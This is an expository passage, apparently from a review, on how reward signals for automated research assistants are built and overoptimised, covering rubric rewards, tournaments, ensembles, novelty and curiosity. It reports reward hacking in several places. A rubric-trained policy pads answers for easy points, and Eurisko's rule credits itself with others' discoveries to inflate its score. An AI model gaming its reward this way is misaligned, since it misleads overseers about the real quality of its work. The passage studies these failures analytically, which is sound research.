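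Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The table shows how often they preferred the trained model's plan.

| Question | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
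| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

The experts' judgments are much better evidence than a vote among language models, although nobody carried out the plans. The experts also considered 84% of the criteria necessary for a good plan. Detailed criteria clearly helped in training. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter model met 29.7% of the criteria when trained with the full method, but only 20.9% when trained without the goal-specific criteria and 19.8% without the general guidelines.

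The grader is a likely cause of the loss of feasibility. During training, its scores for the plans' cost and effort efficiency rose, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, which played no part in the reward, fell. The two graders' overall scores also began to diverge after about step 120, and Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100. Scoring the criteria separately helped them locate the problem, but only because they had a second grader to compare with the first.

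A policy can also raise its reward by repeating the question. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model check which criteria one could infer from the question alone, and it identified 31% of the criteria in Goel's machine-learning set. Some of these are legitimate, because a good plan should respect the constraints in the goal, but a plan that merely restates those constraints can also pass. *PaperGym* takes each question from a paper's goal and background and bases the reference answer on its methods and experiments, which lowered the share of such criteria to 3.7%.

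Wang and colleagues then compared the plans of a small model trained on their *PaperGym* data, one trained on an older set of science rubrics, and an untrained one. In three-way comparisons, a language model preferred the *PaperGym* model's plans 58.1% of the time, the older-rubric model's 28.2%, and the untrained model's 13.7%. Better criteria evidently changed the plans, but no humans judged them in this test.

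### When criteria make up for each other

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests most directly whether summing is the problem. The team trained a small model on medical questions several times, using the same criteria but changing how they were combined into a reward. They then used a language model to score the answers on two measures. Coverage is the score on criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it.

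| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria scored separately, then summed | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 35.0 | 36.8 |

In the summed version, a reminder to drink water can earn as many points as the right decision about whether to call an ambulance. The reminder is much easier to produce, so the policy collected easy points. Given a prompt that mentioned only a baby's fever, it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

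Grouping removes some of this incentive. If qᵢ is 1 when criterion i holds and 0 when it doesn't, and group k has weight wₖ, the reward is

R = Σ wₖ × (product of all qᵢ in group k) / Σ wₖ

Suppose one group for a research plan requires a control condition, a large enough sample and a check for confounders. A plan with two of the three earns two thirds of the points under a sum with equal weights, but nothing under this formula. If plans have an adequate sample half the time and a check for confounders 40% of the time, independently, adding a control condition earns the group's points only 20% of the time. The formula therefore gives the policy a stronger incentive to complete a sound design than to meet only some of the requirements.

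In the best variant, a group of criteria also fails if the answer makes a specified error, such as delaying urgent care, regardless of what else it contains. But in medicine, a judge who read the whole list and gave one score did almost exactly as well. Scoring the criteria separately and adding up the results did worse than giving one overall score. This gives developers good reason to examine how a score is produced before they abandon scores altogether.

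None of the versions trained on these rewards regained the untrained model's appropriateness, but a model trained instead to imitate sample answers from the same dataset reached 66.3. In one set of runs, summing the criteria lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps, and it ended at 23.8. With the rewritten groups, it was still 50.3 after 50 steps but ended at 35.3. The groups' scores are still added together, so the policy could still gain reward by writing more. In science, summing lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points. The rewritten groups recovered 7.5 of those points, and the methods that kept the original wording recovered at most 3.2.

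A rule that every part of a group must hold also depends on the judge checking each part. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly credited a criterion. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In another 35%, the judge filled in something the answer left unsaid, and in the remaining 29% it accepted something that was only related to what the criterion required.

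Another approach is to change which criteria count during training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of them at each step, so that the policy couldn't rely on the same easy points every time. All answers to the same question were scored on the same remaining criteria, which kept their scores comparable. Dropout slowed overoptimisation but didn't stop it. On science questions, a stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and 18.0 and 16.4 points with it.

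Near-duplicate criteria weaken this method. If three criteria in a rubric are versions of the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues got better results by removing similar criteria as a group.

Developers can also repair the rubric. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) revised rubrics by comparing several excellent and varied answers to find criteria that separate excellent answers from good ones. Models trained on these rubrics kept their gains longer before declining. *RubricArmor* (2026) likewise tries to remove rubric defects before training begins.

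The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), which advocates rubrics, argues that scalar rewards fail in practice because theory makes their failure unavoidable. It cites a proof that any finite, fixed set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. But a fixed rubric is also such a set, so the proof applies to it too. The proof therefore supports revising rubrics more than it supports choosing them over a scalar reward.

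### Reasons and criticism in words

A judge can write down its reasons before giving a verdict. Goel and colleagues found that their grader was too lenient until they told it to list a plan's weaknesses first, which also brought its verdicts closer to those of larger models. Agreement with people is harder to achieve. When three frontier models used the guidelines from the human study, their majority verdict had a kappa of 0.297 with the experts' consensus, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the models were informative on average but unreliable about any particular plan.

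*Open Rubric System* (2026) compares two answers on each criterion separately and combines the results outside the judge. A developer can then see which criterion decided a comparison and edit the principles behind it. The policy still learns only from the combined result.

An AI system can use a criticism such as "the experiment has no control group" directly if it revises its work instead of changing its parameters. Google's Co-Scientist does this with scientific hypotheses, which its agents repeatedly generate, criticise and refine. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, automated evaluations found that the hypotheses kept improving as the system used more computing time. Revision needs no reward, but the system still needs a way to decide which revisions to keep.

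*PaperGym* uses written criteria during training. The policy writes a plan without access to the rubric. A second copy of the model, the teacher, is given the rubric and computes the probability it would assign to each next word of the plan. Training then moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the rubric calls for a control group, the teacher can assign a higher probability to mentioning one at the right point in the plan, whereas an ordinary reward would raise or lower the probability of the whole plan.

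An 8-billion-parameter model averaged 33.7 on five benchmarks before training, 35.8 with the teacher alone, 35.9 with an ordinary rubric reward alone, and 38.6 with the teacher first and then the reward. The two kinds of feedback seem to complement each other. But richer feedback can still lead to overfitting. In a longer run with a smaller model, the teacher's benefit peaked at about step 200 and then declined.

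### Tournaments and Elo ratings

Comparing whole ideas avoids the need to score each criterion. Google DeepMind (2026) describes an idea tournament in which Co-Scientist ranks its hypotheses by Elo ratings while bringing in new knowledge. In an Elo system, the expected result for A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. After the comparison, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the steps. B's rating changes by the same amount in the other direction. This is a way of estimating Bradley–Terry scores one comparison at a time. A lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%.

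Like other Bradley–Terry scores, the ratings cannot represent a cycle in the preferences. Suppose three ideas start at 1,200 with K = 32, and A beats B, B beats C, and then C beats A. A, B and C end at 1,198.5, 1,200.7 and 1,200.8. This ranking reflects only the order in which the matches took place. A developer can recover the cycle from the match records if the system keeps them.

An Elo tournament can still help allocate effort, because the system can add ideas at any time and spend more comparisons on the leading ones. Researchers confirmed some of Co-Scientist's proposals in the laboratory, including new drug candidates and combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia. This is good evidence that the whole system can find worthwhile hypotheses. It is weaker evidence that the ranking is accurate, because checking that would also require testing low-ranked hypotheses.

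### Seeking an equilibrium

Nash learning from human feedback does without a score for each idea. Its preference model estimates the probability that one answer beats another, and it can represent circles. Training then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing its own policy. Since the game is symmetric, no opponent can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

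Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 90%. C has the highest average win rate, 60%, so a policy that maximises Bradley–Terry scores would always propose C, although C loses to B 70% of the time. The equilibrium policy proposes A with probability 2/7, B with probability 4/7 and C with probability 1/7. Against a rival that always proposes C, it wins

2/7 × 0.1 + 4/7 × 0.7 + 1/7 × 0.5 = 0.5

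and it also wins exactly half the time against A and against B. C is the favourite of the score-based policy but the equilibrium policy's rarest choice.

This method also solves the problem of variants in the earlier example of cautious and adventurous scientists. A beat the other ideas in at least 60% of comparisons, so the equilibrium policy always proposes A, however many variants of the long shot someone adds. But the method still ignores how strongly people feel, so the adventurous 40% never get the long shot.

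Developers can approximate an equilibrium by letting a policy compete with copies of itself and rewarding each answer for its chance of winning. The reward is again a single number, but it depends on the current opponent. When preferences form a circle, the policy can keep switching from one idea to another, so these methods average over past policies or penalise large changes. Tong's tournament resembles one round of this process, since it rewards each idea for beating others from the same policy.

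Finding an equilibrium does not correct a bias in the judge. If the preference model always favours the longer of two proposals, the longest proposal beats every other and becomes the equilibrium. The method preserves the structure of the recorded preferences, which is valuable if those preferences are right.

### Caution where judges disagree

A reward ensemble consists of several reward models, for example with different training data. The developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

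score = mean − λ × standard deviation

Suppose three models give idea A scores of 9, 3 and 3, and idea B scores of 5, 5 and 4. A has the higher mean, 5.0 to 4.7. Subtracting one standard deviation (λ = 1) lowers A's score to 2.2 and B's to 4.2. If the 9 is one model's mistake, this penalty prevents the policy from exploiting it.

The models may also disagree about an original idea because it resembles nothing in their training data or because they have learned different values. A penalty for disagreement then steers the policy towards conventional work. A lab could instead treat disagreement as a reason to ask a person or run a pilot study, which costs more but doesn't assume that the lowest score is right.

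Ensembles work best when the models make different mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites research by Eisenstein and colleagues which found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Shared errors are a likely reason. In the cases Mahmoud and colleagues examined, a weak judge made about seven times as many errors as a strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that an ensemble of reward models trained on LLM ratings could also agree almost perfectly and still be wrong about what a researcher values.

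### A reward for discovery in six parts

Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, propose a system that chooses and revises its own research problems. Before an experiment, a verifier would separately predict whether it is valid, has supporting evidence, can distinguish between explanations, is feasible and is safe. The system could then reject a proposal that fails one of these checks. For learning, however, they combine the feedback from each step into

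r = w₁K + w₂I + w₃R + w₄V − w₅C − w₆O

where K is progress in knowledge that outside evidence supports, I is information gained, R is how well the system revised its views, V is the quality of validation, C is cost and O is risk. With equal weights, an experiment with an information gain of 0.9 and a risk of 0.5 earns as much as one with a gain of 0.4 and no risk, if they are otherwise the same. Six named parts are easier to inspect than one opaque score, but someone still has to set the weights.

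The paper's evidence comes from GALILEO, a system that designs peptides (short chains of amino acids) as possible drugs. Robots made and tested the candidates over five rounds, and the results changed which designs and assays came next. In the fourth round, the system returned to designs it had dropped. Two of the resulting peptides were active in organoids (miniature tissues grown from patients' cells), with half-maximal effects at 18.9 and 0.74 micromoles per litre.

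This is evidence that laboratory results can redirect a search. Yang, Yin and Wu present it as support for that loop and don't claim it solves general discovery. It doesn't test the six-part reward, and the paper's schemes for training and evaluating such a system are proposals.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it preserves | Where one number returns | Main cost | Evidence on overoptimisation |
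|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector rewards and Pareto fronts | The score on each criterion | At each policy update or final choice | Long shortlists or several policies | Separate scores revealed a loss of feasibility in *COGTRL* but didn't prevent it |
| Thresholds and grouped criteria | Requirements that nothing can offset | In the ranking of what passes, or the sum over groups | Someone must set the limits and groups | Grouping reduced the damage in medicine but didn't remove it |
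| Summed rubrics | Readable reasons for a score | In the total | One verdict per criterion, and careful writing | Repeated declines; dropout and better criteria slowed them |
| Written reasons and criticism | What is wrong and how to fix it | In the verdict, or the choice of revision | Longer judgements | Stricter grading, but *PaperGym*'s teacher still overfitted |
| Elo tournaments | The result of each match, if recorded | In the rating | Many comparisons | Co-Scientist's laboratory results don't isolate the ranking |
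| Equilibrium methods | Circles in preferences | In the win rate against the current opponent | Less stable training | No protection in theory from a biased judge |
| Ensembles | Disagreement between judges | In the mean, minimum or penalised score | Several models to train and run | Less reward hacking, but not none |

The best controlled of these experiments compared rubric rewards in medicine, and every reward in it was a scalar. It shows that some ways of producing a scalar resist overoptimisation better than others. To test whether a policy does better without a scalar, an experiment would have to give one policy the judgements as a total and another policy the same judgements separately, then compare the results with an independent standard.

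Such an experiment should also include a scalar policy whose training is stopped before its performance declines. In the dropout experiment on science questions, the stronger judge's score for the ordinary policy peaked at 67.5. The policies with dropout peaked only slightly higher, at 69.4 and 69.8. Later, between steps 400 and 600, they averaged 56.8 and 57.4, against 50.4 for the ordinary policy. Most of dropout's advantage therefore came from limiting the decline after the point where a developer should have stopped training.

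Finding that point normally requires a better judge, which in this experiment cost 20 times as much per word as the one used for training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible substitute. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns what it can from the rubric. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point when a panel of stronger judges rated the policy highest. Measuring the difference takes little compute, but it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

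## Can novelty, surprise or interest replace a fixed goal?

The methods in the previous section all start from somebody's judgement of which ideas are good. Another tradition instead rewards a system for finding things that are new, surprising or interesting, in the hope that some will turn out to be valuable. This is appealing because nobody can describe a discovery before anyone has imagined it. It might also seem safe from Goodhart's law, since it sets no target for the system to game.

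### Programs with hand-written interests

Douglas Lenat's 1976 program AM explored elementary mathematics without a theorem to prove, using 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM used some to choose promising topics and experiments and others to judge its discoveries for utility and "interestingness". It arrived at concepts such as prime numbers and then stalled. Haase (1987) writes in *Discovery Systems* that the expected generation of automated super-mathematicians never appeared.

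Lenat's *EURISKO* explains both AM's success and its failure. AM made new concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language LISP. LISP is so closely related to mathematics that a small change to the code for a useful concept often produced another useful concept. Some of what looked like good taste therefore came from LISP. But AM couldn't invent heuristics for the new fields it opened up, so it had to explore them with heuristics made for other fields.

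Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could change its heuristics as well as its concepts. Each heuristic and concept had a number called its Worth (650 for set union), which affected how much attention it got. The journalist George Johnson recounts that in 1981 Eurisko won a tournament of the war game Traveller with a fleet based on principles it had found with some help from Lenat.

Eurisko had no fixed research goal, but it favored rules with a high score, called Worth. One of the rules it wrote soon had almost the highest possible Worth. Lenat found that after other rules made valuable discoveries, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers, raising its Worth without discovering anything. He eventually had to put some of the code where the rules couldn't edit it.

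### Looking for whatever is new

Novelty search, which Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed around 2010, goes further and drops the measure of quality. Their best-known experiment evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a deceptive maze, where some dead ends came very near the exit and the real route first led away from it. Using the obvious reward, closeness to the exit, left many robots in the dead ends and solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs.

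Novelty search ignored the exit. It rewarded a robot for finishing somewhere that other robots hadn't:

novelty(x) = average distance from x to the k most similar behaviours so far

Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs, because robots stopped earning a reward for reaching a dead end once enough others had been there. Scientific goals can be misleading in the same way, as accuracy was in the early decades of Copernicus's astronomy.

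However, the maze had walls, so a robot that kept going to new places had to find the exit eventually. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze to the space outside, robots could be novel by wandering off in any direction, and novelty search rarely found the exit either. The space of possible hypotheses is more like the open maze. Someone also has to decide what makes two behaviours different. Lehman and Stanley compared final positions, but if they had compared wheel speeds, a robot could have been novel while driving in circles. For research ideas, a measure of difference based on wording would reward an old experiment described in new words.

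Quality-diversity methods select for quality as well as variety. One of them, MAP-Elites, divides the possibilities into cells and keeps the best solution found in each. For research ideas, a cell might be a combination of a problem and a method, and a new idea would have to beat only the current idea in its cell. MAP-Elites would keep the best idea in a cell even if an idea from another cell beat it on every criterion, whereas a Pareto front would drop it.

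The stored alternatives are useful when circumstances change. Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) built an archive of about 13,000 ways for a six-legged robot to walk. When they damaged one of its legs, the robot tried other walks from the archive and within two minutes found one that worked. A lab with an archive of ideas could similarly return to a neglected method when a new instrument made it practical.

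The score within each cell is still a proxy. If a judge overrates everything that uses a fashionable method, an ordinary ranking might fill the whole shortlist with such ideas. An archive confines them to their own cells, but the top-scoring idea in each cell still tends to be one that the judge overrated.

### Interest as learning

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of artificial curiosity, proposed that data are interesting to the extent that a learner is getting better at predicting them. A learner that predicts data well can also store them in fewer bits, so he called this compression progress:

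interest = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Both terms refer to the same data. Suppose a learner meets three sequences that each take up 1,000 bits in their original form.

| Sequence | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Prediction error | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit repeated | 10 | 10 | Low | 0 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | Always high | 0 |
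| A pattern the learner can find | 1,000 | 300 | High, then lower | 700 |

A simpler way to build curiosity is to reward prediction error, so that an agent seeks out whatever it predicts badly. Such an agent gets stuck on noise. It can earn a reward for as long as it watches television static, because it can never predict the next picture. An automated researcher with this reward might keep returning to an instrument whose loose cable makes the readings unpredictable. A reward for compression progress is zero for static, and it falls to zero for a pattern once the learner has mastered it.

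A reward for learning progress can still favor things of no scientific value. A learner could keep getting rewarded for learning the rules of one invented card game after another. It also gets the same reward for a pattern that is too hard for it as for noise, so the reward gives it no reason to keep working on a deep problem before the first sign of progress.

### Surprise at the result of an experiment

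*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses a related reward to explore scientific data. The system gets a dataset but no research question. Language-model agents propose a hypothesis, write code to test it and interpret the result. The reward is Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the result moves the model's beliefs.

To estimate a belief, the system asks a model n times whether the hypothesis is true, with n = 30 for GPT-4o. It does this once without the result of the experiment and once with it. If the model answers "true" k times before and m times after, the two beliefs are

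prior = Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

posterior = Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (n − k) + (n − m))

A Beta distribution describes uncertainty about a probability, and Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b). Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times before and 3 times after. The prior is Beta(25, 7), with a mean of 0.78, and the posterior is Beta(28, 34), with a mean of 0.45. The Bayesian surprise is the KL divergence between them, about 7.6 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms).

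The formula combines the two sets of answers because the model doesn't do so reliably by itself. In one test, GPT-4o started with a belief of 0.96 that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers averaged 0.51, about what would be expected with no initial belief, while the formula gave 0.74.

In the original version, a result counted as a surprise only if the mean belief crossed 0.5 or landed exactly on it. This rule gives odd results in some cases.

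| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Counts as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 0.78 | 0.45 | Yes |
| 16 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 0.53 | 0.48 | Yes |
| 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 0.97 | 0.52 | No |

In the second case the model starts out unsure and its belief shifts slightly, while in the third a unanimous belief nearly reverses. In February 2026 the team replaced the all-or-nothing reward with one proportional to the change in the mean. They also replaced true-or-false answers with five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

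The system organises its hypotheses as a tree, in which each new one builds on the experiments above it. To decide which branch to extend, it calculates

surprises in branch / visits to branch + C × √(2 ln(visits to parent) / visits to branch)

The first part favours branches that have produced many surprises, and the second favours branches the system has hardly explored. Suppose C is 1 and the parent has had 25 visits. A branch with 8 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.97, while a branch with 1 surprise in 4 visits scores 1.52, so the system runs its next experiment on the second branch. With 500 experiments on each of 21 datasets, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler strategies. But when the team used the reasoning model o4-mini instead of GPT-4o, a greedy search that always followed the best branch did just as well.

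### Did people find the surprises valuable?

Agarwal and colleagues compared Bayesian surprise with three rewards based on the model's own judgment of whether a hypothesis is surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field judged the hypotheses each search found. The table gives their average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward that guided the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
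|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model's rating of surprise | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model's rating of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model's rating of utility | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column is strong evidence that measuring a change in belief works much better than asking a model whether it is surprised. Participants' ignorance of the subject doesn't seem to explain the result, because the figure was still 0.62 among those most familiar with the data. But the judgements were quick, with the median participant taking 20 minutes to assess 20 hypotheses.

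The other two columns matter more for scientific taste, but people found the hypotheses about equally interesting and useful whichever reward had guided the search. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and utility are too vague to steer a search. Alternatively, surprise may have little to do with value, at least among hypotheses like these. The study can't separate the two explanations. The study also didn't compare these hypotheses with randomly chosen ones, so it doesn't show that any of the four rewards made the results more interesting.

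Research by Feng Shi and James Evans, which the team cites, offers a better argument for surprise. They found that papers with surprising combinations of content tend to have more impact. But these were published papers, and reviewers had presumably rejected many surprising claims that were wrong. An automated researcher gets its reward before anyone has reviewed its claims.

### Cheap surprises

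Bayesian surprise is also a single number, and errors can raise it. Suppose a system tests 500 hypotheses to which the model assigns a very low probability, and ten of them are true. If the tests detect 80% of real effects and give a false positive 5% of the time, they will produce 8 real surprises and about 25 false ones. Selecting for surprise therefore selects for errors, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The system's instructions also encourage the agents to look at subsets of the data, and each additional subset adds another chance of a false positive.

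Most of the surprises in AutoDiscovery went the other way, from belief to disbelief. These surprises can be false if the dataset is too small to show a real effect. If a test misses real effects half the time, half of the model's correct predictions of an effect will appear to fail. Annotators examined a sample of 175 experiments on one dataset and judged 98% of them valid and faithfully carried out, but a valid experiment can still give the wrong answer by chance. Repeating each surprising test on data that the search hasn't used would catch many of these errors.

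A system can also be rewarded many times for the same surprise. AutoDiscovery elicits the prior belief without including its earlier discoveries, so if it finds an unexpected link between income and health in the whole population, it can earn a reward again for finding the link among women, and again among men. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) report that experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier results had largely implied 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in the first field and 8 of 32 in the second.

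The team then showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its prior belief. They counted a result as a surprise when the model's mean belief moved by at least 0.3. In runs of 200 experiments, the average number of surprises fell from 85 to 53.

Rewarding the system only for the surprises that remained led to almost the same number of real discoveries as the old reward. Changing which hypotheses the system tested did increase the number. The improved search skips a hypothesis if earlier results have already shifted the model's belief in it by more than 0.2. From the rest, it picks the one least similar to those it has already tested, and it removes duplicates. In runs of 500 experiments, these changes and the new reward together added about 41 surprises, or 31%. Removing duplicates accounted for about half of the gain, and going back to the old reward made little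 difference.

This is good evidence that a better search procedure can matter more than a better reward. But the measure of success was still the number of surprises, and nobody checked whether the additional ones were more valuable.

A model can also change its belief because it has misread the evidence. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* that "belief change alone is not necessarily progress." They studied a simple research agent on NewtonBench, a benchmark in which agents try to work out altered laws of physics from experiments. In 25% of 243 attempts, the agent made claims that its own data didn't support. Their system, EpiCompass, records which observations support or contradict each hypothesis and which directions remain unexplored. It chooses new hypotheses based on both their evidence and their novelty.

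With the same language model, EpiCompass found the correct law 61% of the time, compared with 47% for the simple agent. Unsupported claims fell to 20% of attempts, and cases where the agent noticed contrary evidence but kept its belief fell from 16% to 10%. Exploring too narrowly fell only from 17% to 15%. Every problem has a hidden correct answer, so the higher accuracy can't simply be a result of odder hypotheses. Having a correct answer to find also means that the system was working towards a fixed goal.

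### Learning what people find interesting

In *OMNI* (2023), Jenny Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Jeff Clune tried to avoid defining interest with a formula. An agent in a simulated world can choose among endless tasks. Its rate of learning shows which ones it is ready for, but these include many dull variations on what it can already do. *OMNI* uses a language model to pick out the interesting ones, on the assumption that the model has learned what people find interesting from its training text.

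Using a language model to filter tasks can remove obviously pointless ones, but the model then has the same weaknesses as other LLM judges. In AutoDiscovery, when the model's own ratings of interest guided the search, people found the resulting hypotheses no more interesting than those from the other searches.

The formula can also be learned. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces FERMAT, an environment in which a program starts with a few concepts and constructs definitions, conjectures and proofs. A language model writes short Python functions that score how interesting each concept is, and the program uses these scores to choose what to develop next. The functions that lead to the most discoveries are kept and used as examples for writing new ones. The table shows the average number of known concepts and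 results rediscovered in a one-minute run from each of three starting points.

| Measure of interest | Zero and "next number" | Basic arithmetic | A finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choices) | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| Novelty | 4.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Comprehensibility (few construction steps) | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Learned | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Learned, with a library of reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |

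Comprehensibility was the best hand-written measure, and novelty was hardly better than chance. But the published novelty formula scores a concept higher when many others have the same examples, so this may not be a fair test of novelty.

The learned measures did much better, especially when the program started from basic arithmetic. They still relied on a fixed goal, but it was used to train the measures instead of to guide the program's individual choices. A measure was kept only if it led to items on a list of textbook mathematics (180 of them in number theory). Even so, Tsoukalas and colleagues found that some of the best measures overrated the concept "equals", which was useful early on but later led to many redundant or empty statements. Whether a measure trained to rediscover known mathematics would find good new mathematics is an open question.

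In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) instead looked at which theorems mathematicians single out. One source was Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, whose contributors list the main results of each file. Gangloff measured how often a method ranks a listed theorem above an unlisted one from the same subfield, so guessing would score 50%. The length of the proof relative to the statement, a popular measure of interest, scored 69%. A weighted combination of features scored 78%, an LLM judge that saw only the statement scored 76%, and the two together scored 81%. Adding data on how often later proofs used a theorem didn't improve the prediction. This means much of what mathematicians notice is visible as soon as someone proves the theorem.

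Weights fitted to a single subfield, such as algebra or probability, did slightly worse than weights fitted to all of them. Mathematicians favoured theorems that were new compared with earlier ones and whose proofs drew on a long chain of results from several subfields. They were less likely to single out a theorem if a language model assigned a low probability to the wording of its statement. This shows that a system can't treat novelty and every kind of surprise as the same thing. It is still compatible with the case for Bayesian surprise, since a statement can have ordinary wording and change what people believe.

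These features predict interest among theorems that people chose to write down. A system that optimised them could easily find theorems that score well but interest almost no one. The value of the trillionth digit of π takes one line to state and an enormous calculation to prove, but hardly anyone cares about it. Gangloff found a related weakness by having a language model write dull variants of real theorems. Without clues from the surrounding text, the features picked out the real theorem 33% of the time, compared with 21% for a random choice. An automated researcher would have to make many such choices, because it can produce any number of variants of each result.

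Definitions were harder to judge than theorems. Features available at the start scored only 61% at predicting which definitions contributors listed as important, while later use scored 68%. A system that invents concepts may therefore have to keep some for a while before it can tell which are worth having.

### Curiosity in the service of a goal

A developer can also add curiosity to an ordinary reward. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for problems where software can score every solution, such as packing circles into a square. The language model keeps training while it works on the problem. With an ordinary reward alone, it tends to settle on whatever has scored well so far and abandon approaches that might have improved with more work.

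CURIO trains a small second model to predict how the language model's internal state will change after each token it writes. The prediction error, adjusted to a common scale, gives a bonus b for that token:

training signal = task signal + η × b

The bonus applies only where the language model chose a token outside its most probable options, to encourage less predictable output. The weight η declines during training, which shifts the emphasis from exploring to improving the best solutions.

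The bonus comes from prediction error, so it could reward noise. The design avoids part of this problem because the second model is given the token the language model picked and only has to predict its effect. But Feng and colleagues warn that a high error doesn't prove that an idea is new, since it may reflect the second model's limits. The second model could also learn to represent every state the same way, which would make everything predictable and remove the bonus.

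Averaged over three runs, CURIO did better than the same training without curiosity on five of six mathematics problems, and matched the best reported result on circle packing. The largest gain was 18.3%, on a problem about Hadamard matrices. It also achieved gains of up to 10.8% on programs that remove noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. On circle packing and a problem posed by Paul Erdős, its programs were more varied than those from ordinary training in all four stages of the run, though programs that look different can use the same idea.

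Here curiosity only widens the search, and the system still uses the task's own score to choose the best solution. If the bonus rewards something pointless, the system wastes computing time but doesn't choose the pointless solution. An automated researcher that chooses its own problems has no such score, so it would need another way to find out that what interested it wasn't worth pursuing.

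## Can an automated researcher revise its standard of value?

The most direct way to find out whether a line of work is worth pursuing is to pursue it. Scientists do this constantly, and the results change both what they believe and what they look for next. Even a reward that was good at the start can't change in this way if developers fix it before training.

Some of these changes take decades. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that goes unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracts many citations. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this in 22 million papers. For each paper, they draw a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year. They then add up how far the real counts fall below the line:

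B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), summed from publication to the best year

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper whose citations grow steadily has a B of 0. One with no citations in its first ten years and 20 in the eleventh has a B of 0 + 2 + 4 + … + 18 = 90, which is enough for the top 1%. The table shows some of the most extreme cases.

| Paper | Published | Awakened |
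|---|---|---|
| Pearson on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 |
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 |
| Wilson on confidence intervals for a proportion | 1927 | 1999 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 |
| Hummers and Offeman on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 |

Chance doesn't explain such delays. When Ke and colleagues randomly reassigned the citations among physics papers, keeping the dates in order, no paper scored above 30, but one real physics paper scored 1,722. About 80% of the top 1,000 sleeping beauties got at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines. A judge trained on the opinions of such a paper's own field would therefore miss much of its later value.

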